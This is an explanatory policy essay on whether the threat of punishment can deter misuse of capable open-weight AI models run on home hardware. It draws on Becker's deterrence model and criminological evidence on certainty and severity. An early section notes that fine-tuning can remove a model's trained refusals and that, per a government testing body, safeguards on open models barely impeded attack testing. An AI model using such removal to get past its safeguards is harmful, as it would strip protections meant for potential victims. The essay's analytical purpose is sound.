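# Punishment as a deterrent to AI misuse once capable models run on cheap local hardware

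## What it means for an AI capability to be fully diffused

An AI capability is fully diffused when anyone can use it on cheap hardware, with no company in between that could refuse a request, record it or switch the service off. Most people in 2026 instead use AI through an app whose owner runs the model on its own computers and can see what users ask for. That company can stop some offences before they happen. Once a capability has fully diffused, the state can influence its users mainly through deterrence, the prospect that police will find whoever did the harm and a court will punish them.

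Four kinds of misuse are useful for judging how well the threat of punishment deters people. Some people make sexual images of adults without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and AI makes both easier to produce. Fraudsters use models to write, speak and impersonate people. Intruders use them to find and exploit flaws in software. A very small number of people may attempt mass harm, for instance with a pathogen. A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate has little in common with a professional fraud gang, so there is no reason to expect the same threat to work equally well on both.

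### Open weights and local use

A large language model is essentially "an enormous collection of numbers", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights, and everything the model can do depends on them. Anyone with the file containing the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Developers of closed models keep this file private and sell access to the model, while developers of open-weight models publish it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. This distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

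Users usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. This round is short compared with the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts. Fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

The provider of a closed model can interfere with an offender in several ways, all of which depend on every request passing through its machines. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and it can add separate filters that screen requests and replies. It can log conversations, notice that one customer has spent a week on fake bank letters, and close the account. It can give the police the customer's name, payment details and messages. If a new trick gets past the filters, the provider can repair them the next day or withdraw the model.

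A downloaded copy runs on the user's computer, without the filters that ran as separate programs on the provider's servers. The developer has no account to close and no log of use, so it has nothing to report. Repairs reach only users who choose to install them, and deleting the official download page does not remove copies that others already hold and can pass on. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that anyone with the file can often reverse them easily. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely impeded the testers' work with recent open models.

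The same features make open weights useful to honest people. The benefits AISI lists are private hosting that sends no data to the developer, adaptation to special tasks, a version that nobody can alter or discontinue, and safety research that needs access to the weights. A hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building wants a model that no provider monitors. The problem has no easy technical fix because the privacy that protects those records also protects fraudsters.

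### How long diffusion takes

Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. The estimate most relevant to cheap local hardware comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In 2025 it estimated that models able to run on one top-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the best performance any model had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch adds that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

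For open-weight models of any size the gap is smaller. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the most recent measurement, dates from December 2026. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model with the same score were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases were mostly two to six months behind.

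These numbers depend on how the gap is measured. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Private questions are harder to train towards, so the longer gap is probably the better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar tasks. For computer intrusion, AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, writing for Epoch in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a similar figure. Price is not a barrier either. AISI paid about $85 to run one long simulated network attack on a closed Claude model, and estimates that the same attack would cost $46 on the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

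Publishing a model's weights does not by itself fully diffuse its capabilities. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is built, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. The best gaming card in Epoch's estimate holds 32 gigabytes, so an individual would need more than forty of them. The models that Epoch counted as fitting on one card have around 33 billion parameters or fewer.

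A capability spreads in stages. It appears first in a closed model, whose provider has all the powers described above. Some months later a very large open model matches it, and anyone who can rent data-centre machines can use that model without the developer's knowledge, though the firm renting out the machines still knows who is paying. Later, a model small enough for a home computer reaches the same level, and people can then use the capability without going through any company. If Epoch's 2025 estimate still holds, a gaming card in December 2026 can run models roughly as capable as those the best laboratories were selling between December 2025 and June 2026.

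The four kinds of misuse are at different stages of diffusion. Image generators with public weights have run on ordinary graphics cards since 2022, so the ability to make sexual images is already fully diffused. Writing a persuasive fraudulent message doesn't require a frontier model either. The largest models are still better at carrying out a long intrusion without human help. Causing mass harm also takes materials, equipment and practical skill that an attacker can't download.

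### A safeguard applied before release

If nobody can control a model after publication, the obvious alternative is to publish a less dangerous one. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both from the version meant for release and kept the general coding material.

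Moonshot then compared the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make that program run code of the attacker's choosing. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released one on 81 per cent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Even with the cuts, the new open model was far more capable at attack than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored only 33.3 per cent on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

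Moonshot wanted only to avoid pushing the limit of attack capability with an open release, and it argued that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, for example when they audit old code that rarely gets a security review. AISI's tests confirm that the cuts changed little. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated networks, making it the first open-weight model to reach that level.

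Removing data has one advantage over training a model to refuse. The model lacks the knowledge, so there is no refusal to undo. But much of the harmful skill seems to come with being good at programming, so a developer who wanted a harmless model would probably have to publish one that is bad at programming, which few developers will do.

### Restriction, resilience and punishment

People who accept that capable open models carry risks still disagree about what to do, and the disagreement turns largely on the lag.

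Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* sets out the case for stopping dangerous models from spreading before rejecting it, and treats a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as the clearest statement of that case. Supporters of nonproliferation argue that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that enough people would want to try, that present defences cannot reliably stop them, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or millions. They conclude that governments must track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models open to such misuse, and require technical safeguards on the rest.

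Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts the argument's premises but objects to its conclusion because of how costs change. The price of training the best model keeps rising, but the price of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly after the first model gets there. A government worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would therefore have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

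Supporters of restriction reply that although a ban cannot reach a file on a private disk, it can reach the websites that host models and the cloud firms that rent out the machines on which the biggest ones run. These companies can be found and have something to lose. Casual offenders might well give up if they had to hunt for an illegal copy. The strength of this argument depends on how far a capability has diffused. It is strongest for intrusion, where the largest models matter most, and weakest for sexual images, where the tools are already on home computers. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

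The second camp focuses on resilience, which means making targets harder to harm and quicker to recover, whoever attacks them and with whatever tool. Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare by helping utilities rework their security, building defensive software with the best closed models, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She favours limited delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer, but she rejects indefinite delay. This puts her closer to the first camp than the title of her essay implies. She also acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, and AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months for intrusion gives that concern some support.

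Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, reach a similar position in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying researchers to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and learning to install repairs faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of organisations to act together, which they think the American federal government is bad at. It is much easier to issue an order to a handful of AI companies.

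Resilience also protects some victims better than others. A bank can pay to add a check before large transfers, and a hospital can pay to back up its records, but people can't protect their likeness from a stranger who has their photograph and an image generator.

Punishment rarely figures in this debate as a programme of its own. Toner sketches defensive measures without mentioning police or courts. Kapoor and Narayanan make the main argument for punishment, though for another purpose. They argue that limiting what companies may release burdens toolmakers and the law-abiding public, who are not the people doing the harm. Punishment puts the burden on the person responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a case in which American lawmakers chose to place it there. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making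 information on the internet, but the version that eventually passed covered only those who knowingly aided a crime.

The case against relying on punishment is equally clear. Punishment comes after the harm, which could be as severe as a pandemic, and it works only if offenders expect to be caught. When a model runs locally, investigators lose the provider's logs, one of the simpler ways to find offenders. Governments can combine all three approaches, and new laws already place some duties on hosts and developers as well as users. How much punishment can contribute to that mix is an empirical question, and criminologists have terms for discussing it.

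### The terms of deterrence

General deterrence is the effect that the threat of punishment has on the public, as distinct from the effect of a punishment on the person who receives it. It is the more important effect for fully diffused AI, because far more people could misuse a local model than any police force could arrest.

Certainty is the probability that an offence leads to a sanction. Most research measures an earlier step, the probability that the police apprehend the offender. Severity is how heavy the sanction is, usually the length of a sentence or the size of a fine. A legislature can raise severity quickly by amending a statute, but certainty depends on investigators, evidence, victims who come forward and foreign governments that cooperate.

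Two rates describe how often police catch offenders, and they can differ greatly. The detection rate is the share of all offences, reported or not, whose offender the police identify and apprehend. The clearance rate is the share of recorded offences that the police count as solved. Suppose that fraudsters commit 1,000 offences in a town, that victims report 200 of them, and that the police record all 200 and arrest the offender in 50. The clearance rate is 25 per cent and the detection rate is 5 per cent. If the courts then punish 20 of the 50, the certainty of a sanction is 2 per cent. Police forces publish the clearance rate because they can count it. The detection rate can only be estimated, because victims never report or never notice some crimes, but it is the rate that matters to somebody deciding whether to commit an offence.

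## The calculation a would-be offender makes

Someone deciding whether to commit an offence can compare what they would gain with what they might lose. The economist Gary Becker built a formal model of this comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He argued that criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, rather than in their basic motives. His model covers tax evasion and traffic offences as well as murder, and it doesn't assume that people know everything or calculate quickly. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) uses Becker's model as its baseline and compares committing a crime to buying a lottery ticket.

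### Becker's model

In Becker's model, a court convicts the offender with probability p, leaving them with the income from the offence minus the punishment. With probability 1 − p, the offender keeps all the income. Becker counts satisfaction, such as that from revenge or sexual gratification, as income alongside money, and he converts the punishment into its equivalent in money. The person weights each outcome by its probability, adds the results, and offends if the total is more than they could get from any other use of their time.

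A simplified version needs four quantities. G is the gain and S is the sanction, measured in the same units. The detection rate is p, on the assumption for now that everyone the police catch also receives the sanction. The cost of effort, c, is the time, money and skill that the offence takes whether or not it succeeds. Suppose also that capture costs the offender the gain. The offender then keeps G with probability 1 − p, suffers S with probability p and pays c in every case, so the offence pays when

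(1 − p)G − pS − c > 0.

Solving for p gives p < (G − c)/(G + S). The right-hand side is the threshold detection rate. If the police catch a larger share of offenders than this, an offender can expect to lose more than they gain.

In Becker's own formula, a convicted offender keeps the income and pays a penalty f. For a risk-neutral offender, this is equivalent to losing the gain G and suffering a sanction S if f equals G + S. Courts can't take back some gains, such as the satisfaction of having humiliated somebody. The threshold for such an offence is (G − c)/S, which is only slightly higher than if the gain were forfeited, as long as the sanction is much larger than the gain.

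### When the effort disappears

Suppose an offence has a gain of 1 and a sanction of 20. If the effort costs 0.8, the chance of being caught needed to deter the offender is 0.2/21, or about 1 per cent, so the police need to catch only one offender in 105. If the effort costs nothing, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, and the police must catch one in 21, five times as many. A government that could not raise its detection rate would have to raise the sanction from 20 to 104 to bring the threshold back to one in 105.

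Somebody for whom the effort used to amount to 1.2 would have stayed honest in a country with no police at all, because the effort outweighed the gain. Once the effort disappears, this person has the same threshold as everybody else with that gain and sanction, 4.8 per cent. If the police catch 2 per cent of offenders, the threat of punishment used to be enough to deter the person whose effort was 0.8, and the person whose effort was 1.2 needed no deterrent. After diffusion both of them offend, although neither the detection rate nor the law has changed.

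A local model saves an offender only the work it can do itself. A fraudster must still collect and move the money, and somebody planning mass harm still needs a laboratory. Making sexual images takes hardly any other work, so the model removes nearly all of the effort.

G and S also vary between people. Most people would not make a sexual image of a neighbour at any detection rate, because their gain from it is zero or negative. Becker points out that the same prison term costs more to a person who could earn more outside. Lost jobs and shame likewise add more to the sanction for some people than for others. If effort is free and the gain is 1, a teacher with a career to lose might face a sanction of 100 and have a threshold of 1 per cent, while somebody with little to lose might face a sanction of 5 and have a threshold of 17 per cent. A detection rate of 5 per cent would deter the teacher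 but not the other person.

### The chain behind the detection rate

Before an offender is punished, somebody must notice the harm and report it, investigators must attribute it to a person and find that person, prosecutors must bring a charge, and a court must convict. The probability of punishment is the product of the probabilities of these steps.

Suppose that victims notice half of all offences and report 40 per cent of those they notice. The police trace 10 per cent of the reports to a person they can arrest, prosecutors charge 60 per cent of those people, and courts convict 80 per cent of those charged. The chance that an offence leads to a conviction is then just under 1 per cent, although no step has a success rate below 10 per cent. If victims reported every offence they noticed, the chance would rise to 2.4 per cent. If the police could trace every report, it would rise to 9.6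 per cent.

The product of these probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them. If the police can attribute only 2 per cent of reported offences, then even with perfect reporting, prosecution and conviction, the probability of a sanction is 2 per cent, below the threshold in the example that leaves out effort. Durlauf and Nagin similarly call the police the most important actors in deterrence, since a court can't convict someone nobody has found. Running a model locally makes attribution harder because it removes the provider's logs. The other steps fail for different reasons. For example, an image that its maker never shares may go unnoticed, and a fraud victim may be too embarrassed to report.

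Investigators can sometimes skip the early steps by looking for offenders themselves, for example by posing as buyers in a forum. Failures late in the chain still raise the detection rate that deterrence needs. If courts convict only half of those the police catch, the expected sanction on capture falls from 20 to 10, and the threshold with effort counted as zero rises from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent. An arrest without a conviction is still a penalty, so the true threshold lies between those two percentages.

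### Replacing detection with severity

Detection is expensive, but under the formula a heavier sanction seems to reduce how much of it is needed. If misuse takes no effort and the gain is 1, a sanction of 200 lowers the threshold to 0.5 per cent, and a sanction of 2,000 lowers it to 0.05 per cent. On this reasoning, a state that rarely catches people who misuse local models could impose very heavy punishments on the few it catches.

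Becker worked out when such a policy makes sense. He wanted to find the enforcement that costs society least, and he wrote the total loss as

L = D + C + bpfO.

D is the harm from offences minus the offenders' gains, C is the cost of police and courts, and O is the number of offences. The last term is the cost of punishment, where b is close to zero for fines, which only transfer money, and above one for prison, which also costs the public money. If offenders respond only to the expected punishment, p times f, the state can halve p and double f without changing the number of offences, the harm or the cost of punishment, while spending less on police and courts. Because the state can repeat this step as often as it likes, Becker concluded that for such offenders the loss is smallest when p is close to zero and f is very high.

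Becker thought Jeremy Bentham was right that a punishment should be more severe the less certain it is, if the authorities cannot change the probability of conviction. If they can choose both, certainty and severity should often rise together, as they should for graver offences. Misuse of local models is closer to the first case than most crime is, because the technology itself limits how often offenders can be detected. The argument for severity therefore deserves to be taken seriously, though it has several weaknesses.

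Whether a small chance of a long sentence deters as well as a larger chance of a short one depends on how offenders feel about risk. Gordon Tullock, quoted in *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a 1-in-100 chance of one year in prison or a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten years. Both average about four days. A person who dislikes risk will find the ten-year threat worse, and a person who likes risk will prefer it. Becker showed that if certainty deters more than severity, as judges had long believed, then within his model offenders must on balance like risk. Rare, heavy punishment would then produce more crime than frequent, light punishment with the same average. The paper that quotes Tullock disputes that certainty deters more. It argues that certainty may appear to matter more because of how researchers build their statistical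 models, and that offenders respond to the combined threat. Durlauf and Nagin, reviewing a wider set of studies, conclude that certainty does deter more.

Impatience would also make the certainty of punishment matter more, even for people who dislike gambling. Becker values a prison term as a discounted sum, in which distant years count for less. If an offender counts each year as worth four-fifths of the one before, ten years in prison weigh as much as 4.5 immediate years, twenty years weigh as much as 4.9, and no sentence weighs more than 5. Tullock's ten-year threat would then be less than half as strong as his one-year threat. Lengthening a one-year sentence could make up for at most a fivefold fall in the chance of punishment. Slow investigations would also weaken deterrence, since a sentence that begins three years after the offence would lose about half its weight.

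Fines and damages avoid this problem, but only if the offender can pay them. Under the rule in Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that a court holds the person who caused it liable. A fraudster who takes £5,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of being held liable should therefore owe £500,000. Few fraudsters have that much, and a teenager has almost nothing. Lawyers and economists call people who can't pay for the harm they do judgment-proof. The state can send them to prison instead, but prison is the expensive punishment in Becker's formula, so much of the saving disappears.

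Very heavy penalties can also make punishment less likely. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if they think the punishment excessive. People are probably reluctant to report offences for the same reason. A head teacher might report a pupil over a fake nude if the likely result were a caution, but not if it were ten years in prison.

If every offence carries a severe sentence, little extra punishment is left to deter the graver ones. If making a sexual image carries the same sentence as using it for blackmail, somebody who has already made one risks little more by going on to blackmail. Economists call the additional threat attached to the graver act marginal deterrence, and the usual reference is Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). To preserve that threat, a legislature has to set lighter sentences for lesser offences, which limits how far severity can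 make up for low detection.

### What automation does to the sanction

A model on a home computer can run all night, and a fraudster can send a thousand tailored messages with little more effort than one. The sanction can't keep growing in step with the number of offences indefinitely, because a prison term can't outlast a life and a fine can't take more than the offender owns. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that people who cause harm pay either the full harm or all their assets, whichever is less, so harm beyond their assets gives them no further reason to take care.

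Suppose that the total sanction is 20 however many offences a person commits, each offence brings a gain of 1 and takes no effort, and a captured offender loses all the gains. A person who commits n offences then faces a sanction of 20/n per offence, and can expect to gain overall unless the chance of being caught at some point exceeds n/(n + 20). The table compares this threshold with the chance of capture if each offence separately carries a 1 per cent risk.

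| Offences | Sanction per offence | Threshold for the whole run | Chance of capture at 1% per offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 1% |
| 20 | 1 | 50% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The final column shows a limit on automation. More offences leave more traces, and at a thousand offences capture is so likely that the run is no longer worthwhile. On these numbers, an offender who cared only about the average outcome would do best to stop at about 80 offences, or at two if the sanction grew by 20 with every offence.

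That limit assumes that each offence carries a separate risk of capture, which overstates the police's chances. One person using one method and one false identity will tend to get away with all the offences or none. If the police can't trace the first message, the next thousand may not help them. The chance of capture would then stay near 1 per cent however many offences the person committed, and the offender would have no reason to stop before running out of victims. Many small offences may also produce few complaints. Shavell points out that victims will not sue when their loss is smaller than the cost of suing, and they probably won't report a £20 fraud to the police for the same reason.

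Legislators can raise the maximum penalty, for example by making sentences depend on the number of victims. This helps more with small runs than with large ones, because would-be offenders still give little weight to prison years far in the future and still can't pay large fines.

### Punishing after the harm or regulating before it

If the threat of punishment is weak, a government may prefer to control the dangerous activity in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling accidents, liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, and regulation, which sets requirements beforehand. Shavell argues that the better choice depends on four conditions: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, how likely that person is to escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.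 He developed the argument in later work that also covers crime. All four conditions apply to the user of a local model.

Users know what they intend to do with a model, while the authorities would see the same file on a novelist's computer and a fraudster's. This favours punishing misuse afterwards over restricting models in advance. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of guns. If the state can't tell who will threaten somebody with a gun, it may do best to let people carry guns and punish those who brandish them. The argument favours restrictions in advance when the state knows more than the public, as it might about an insecticide that causes cancer. Dangerous pathogens are probably such a case, since specialists can list many of them in advance.

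People with little money can be easier to deter if the penalty follows the dangerous act rather than the harm. Shavell imagines an act that brings a person 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. A financial penalty imposed only if the harm occurs will deter this person only if they own at least 500, since a tenth of 500 is 50. A penalty that is certain to follow the act itself deters anyone who owns at least 50. This is a good reason to punish dangerous acts without waiting for the damage, but it depends on the penalty being certain. If the authorities notice only one act in ten, as could easily happen with acts on a private computer, the person must again own 500 to be deterred.

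The case for prevention is also stronger when offenders are likely to escape punishment. In Shavell's example, the authorities should fence off a reservoir if they would struggle to catch anyone who polluted it. The provider of a closed model is a similar barrier, and publishing the weights removes it. The authorities can still restrict access to other things an offender needs through the gatekeepers that control them, such as payment firms, social platforms and the sites that host models.

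Administrative cost depends on whom the government would regulate. Courts deal only with cases where somebody has done harm, whereas a regulator has to supervise everybody who might. Shavell notes that society could prevent bad driving by putting a police officer in every car, at absurd expense. Supervising everyone who runs a model at home would be similarly expensive, and most of them are doing nothing wrong. Supervising a few dozen gatekeepers would cost far less.

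In Shavell's 1983 model, regulation does better than liability when the chance of a lawsuit or the injurer's assets are low enough. At intermediate levels, using both usually works best, because the fear of a lawsuit leads the people who pose the largest risks to do more than the rules require. If the chance of a lawsuit is very low, liability adds nothing and regulation should be used alone.

This result doesn't apply directly to local models because it assumes that everybody must meet the regulator's standard before they act. A government can impose that condition on the operator of a nuclear plant, but it has no practical way to do so for a person with a downloaded file. A low chance of capture is normally a reason to regulate, but here the regulator can't reach the user either. Rules for gatekeepers fill part of the gap, since most frauds need a way to move money and most harassment needs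 an audience. They do nothing about a person who makes a sexual image at home with a model already on their computer and never sends it to anyone. In that case, the law depends on the small chance that police search the computer for some other reason.

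## What criminology has found about certainty and severity

Becker's model predicts that a higher chance of capture and a heavier sentence should each reduce crime, but it doesn't specify how strongly people respond to either. Criminologists and economists have tried to measure this since the 1960s. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews their results in *Deterrence* (2017) and concludes that the more effective deterrent is "the certainty of apprehension, not the severity of the ensuing consequences".

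This is narrower than Cesare Beccaria's eighteenth-century maxim that certain punishment deters better than harsh punishment, because nearly all the evidence concerns getting caught, the first step towards punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's work, reports no evidence that making conviction or imprisonment more likely increases deterrence. That is mostly a gap in the research. Nagin says the literature does not address laws that require prison after arrest, which is different from finding that they fail.

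Arrest may deter people whatever the court later decides, because friends, relatives and employers react to it. Criminologists call this fear of arrest.

Crime also affects punishment, which makes deterrence hard to measure. A state with a lot of crime may pass harsher laws, so a simple comparison of states can't separate cause from effect. Prison also reduces crime by keeping offenders locked up, an effect criminologists call incapacitation, which looks much like deterrence in crime statistics. For these reasons, Nagin thinks most studies relating crime to the size of the prison population reveal little about deterrence. The more useful studies rely on events that changed sentences or policing for reasons unrelated to the crime rate.

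### Longer sentences

California's "three strikes" law of 1994 offers a test of whether long sentences deter. Under the law, somebody with two convictions, or strikes, for serious or violent felonies could get 25 years to life for a third felony, even a minor one. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007) compared people with two strikes to people who had also stood trial twice for such felonies but had only one strike, because the court had convicted them of a lesser offence in one of the trials. The people with two strikes faced a far longer sentence for another felony, and police arrested them about 20 per cent less often.

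Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, a review for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, puts the drop at about 15 per cent. He obtained the original data and found that the groups had differed from the start, since people with two strikes averaged 7.6 earlier arrests and the others 8.5. The later difference in arrests was also almost entirely in drug offences. Roodman could see no good reason why the threat of a life sentence would deter drug dealing but not theft, and he concluded that the people with two strikes had probably been less involved with drugs all along.

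Other increases in severity had even less effect. Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, moved gun cases against people with felony records to federal prosecutors, who could seek much longer sentences than state law allowed. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared adult homicide arrests in Richmond with juvenile ones, and compared the city's gun homicide rate with rates in cities that had similar earlier homicide trends. They found no deterrent effect.

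In Florida, people move from juvenile to adult courts when they turn 18, and the penalties rise sharply. David Lee and Justin McCrary followed young people who had been arrested by age 17 and looked for a sudden fall in new arrests at 18. The fall was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey in which young people report their own offences. On average, young men thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults, but they reported no clear reduction in offending. Ignorance of the law therefore can't fully explain why tougher penalties failed to deter them.

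Many American states have also added years to the sentences for crimes committed with guns. Using data from about 500 police jurisdictions between 1965 and 2002, David Abrams found that gun robberies fell after these laws passed. He estimated an elasticity of about −0.1, which implies that a 10 per cent longer sentence would reduce gun robberies by about 1 per cent. Roodman repeated the analysis with monthly data, a different way of filling gaps in the records and twice the population coverage. He could no longer reliably distinguish the fall from a decline that began before the laws.

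Some evidence does favour severity. In *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, Daniel Kessler and Steven Levitt studied Proposition 8, a 1982 California law that lengthened the sentences of people who were going to prison anyway. The extra years begin only when the original sentence would have ended, so any immediate fall in crime caused by the law must come from deterrence. In the year after the law passed, the crimes it covered fell by more than 10 per cent relative to similar crimes it didn't cover. This is evidence of deterrence only if the two sets of crimes would have followed the same trend without the law.

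The largest estimate comes from Italy. In August 2006 the government released about 22,000 people, more than a third of its prisoners, by suspending up to three years of each sentence. Anyone who committed another serious offence within five years would have to serve the suspended part as well. People with the same original sentence could therefore have different amounts suspended, depending on how much they had already served. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova followed the released prisoners for seven months. Each extra month of suspended sentence reduced the chance of returning to prison by 0.16 percentage points, an elasticity of −0.74.

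People with more time left to serve had also spent less time in overcrowded prisons, and prison itself may make people more likely to offend. Roodman still thinks deterrence better explains why they reoffended less. Italian prisons refilled within a couple of years, yet crime settled below its earlier level, which suggests that the released prisoners offended less than the people who replaced them in prison, although they had probably spent longer inside. But he doubts that the result applies to ordinary sentencing laws. The released prisoners each faced a specific sentence if they reoffended, whereas most people have only a vague idea of how a legislature has changed sentences in general.

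David Weisburd, Tomer Einat and Matt Kowalski randomly assigned people who owed court-ordered fines to different methods of collection. People facing an imminent threat of jail were much more likely to pay, even when the stay would be short. Jail was close to certain for those who didn't pay, so the result fits the view that certainty matters most. Nagin points out that it also shows why certainty alone isn't enough, since the punishment has to be unpleasant, although it need not be drastic.

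He concludes from these studies that each additional year of prison deters less than the one before. Introducing a short sentence where there was no penalty may deter many people, while adding five years to an already long sentence deters few or no more. For AI misuse, it is therefore probably better to make harmful acts punishable where they are still legal than to lengthen sentences for fraud and intrusion, which are already crimes.

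### Police numbers and patrols

*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of research by economists, finds considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

In September 1944, the German forces occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply at once, but crimes like fraud rose much less. Modern studies look at smaller changes in policing. Washington's terrorism alert level was raised four times between March 2002 and July 2003. This reportedly put about 50 per cent more police around the National Mall, and Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok found that crime there fell significantly on those days. The alerts had nothing to do with ordinary crime, so the extra police are the likely cause. In Cincinnati, after a police shooting and riots in 2001,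 officers made fewer arrests for minor offences and crime rose.

Chalfin and McCrary (2015), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, used data on American cities from 1960 to 2010 to estimate how crime responds to the size of the police force, correcting for errors in the official counts of officers. They estimated that 1 per cent more officers leads to 0.67 per cent fewer murders, 0.56 per cent fewer robberies and 0.23 per cent fewer burglaries. Crudu and Moharir repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and broadly confirmed the results. McCrary (2018) stresses that these are short-run effects, and treats whether they come from deterrence or from locking up more offenders as a separate question.

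How police are deployed matters as well as how many there are. In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at a random selection of these "hot spots", and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (2015), by Nagin, Solow and Lum, cites a review of 25 tests of such patrols, 20 of which found significant reductions in crime without pushing it into nearby streets. An experiment in Kansas City in the 1970s found no benefit from more patrols spread at random, but it had serious flaws.

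### Sentinels and apprehension agents

Nagin distinguishes two roles that police play in deterring crime. As sentinels, they prevent an offence when a would-be offender sees them and gives up. As apprehension agents, they try to catch offenders afterwards. Most of the strong evidence on policing concerns sentinels. *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, a January 2026 brief from the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures, likewise cites studies in which extra police reduced crime through deterrence rather than by making more arrests for serious offences.

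Nagin and colleagues built the idea into a model similar to Becker's. Each potential target carries its own risk of apprehension, written pₐ, and an offender chooses a target only if

G − pₐpₛS − C > K.

G is the gain, pₛ is the probability of a sanction after apprehension, and S is everything the offender loses through that sanction, including social standing. C covers burdens unrelated to the sanction, such as shame or a victim's resistance, and K is the smallest profit that makes the crime worthwhile. For each target, the offender will accept risk only up to a limit. A police officer on the corner can raise the risk for nearby houses above that limit.

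Clearance rates are a poor guide to deterrence because they measure only the risk in the crimes that people chose to commit. Suppose burglars face a 5 per cent risk of being caught at six houses in a street and a 40 per cent risk at the other four, and won't accept more than 10 per cent. They burgle only the first six, and the police clear 5 per cent of burglaries. If new patrols raise the risk at three of those houses to 40 per cent, burglaries fall by half, but the clearance rate is still 5 per cent.

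No police officer or model provider is watching a person who misuses a local model, so the state must rely mostly on catching people afterwards. There is much less evidence that this deters crime than that police presence does. Nagin and colleagues cite only "a few suggestive studies", which found that after an arrest, people raise their estimate of the risk of being caught.

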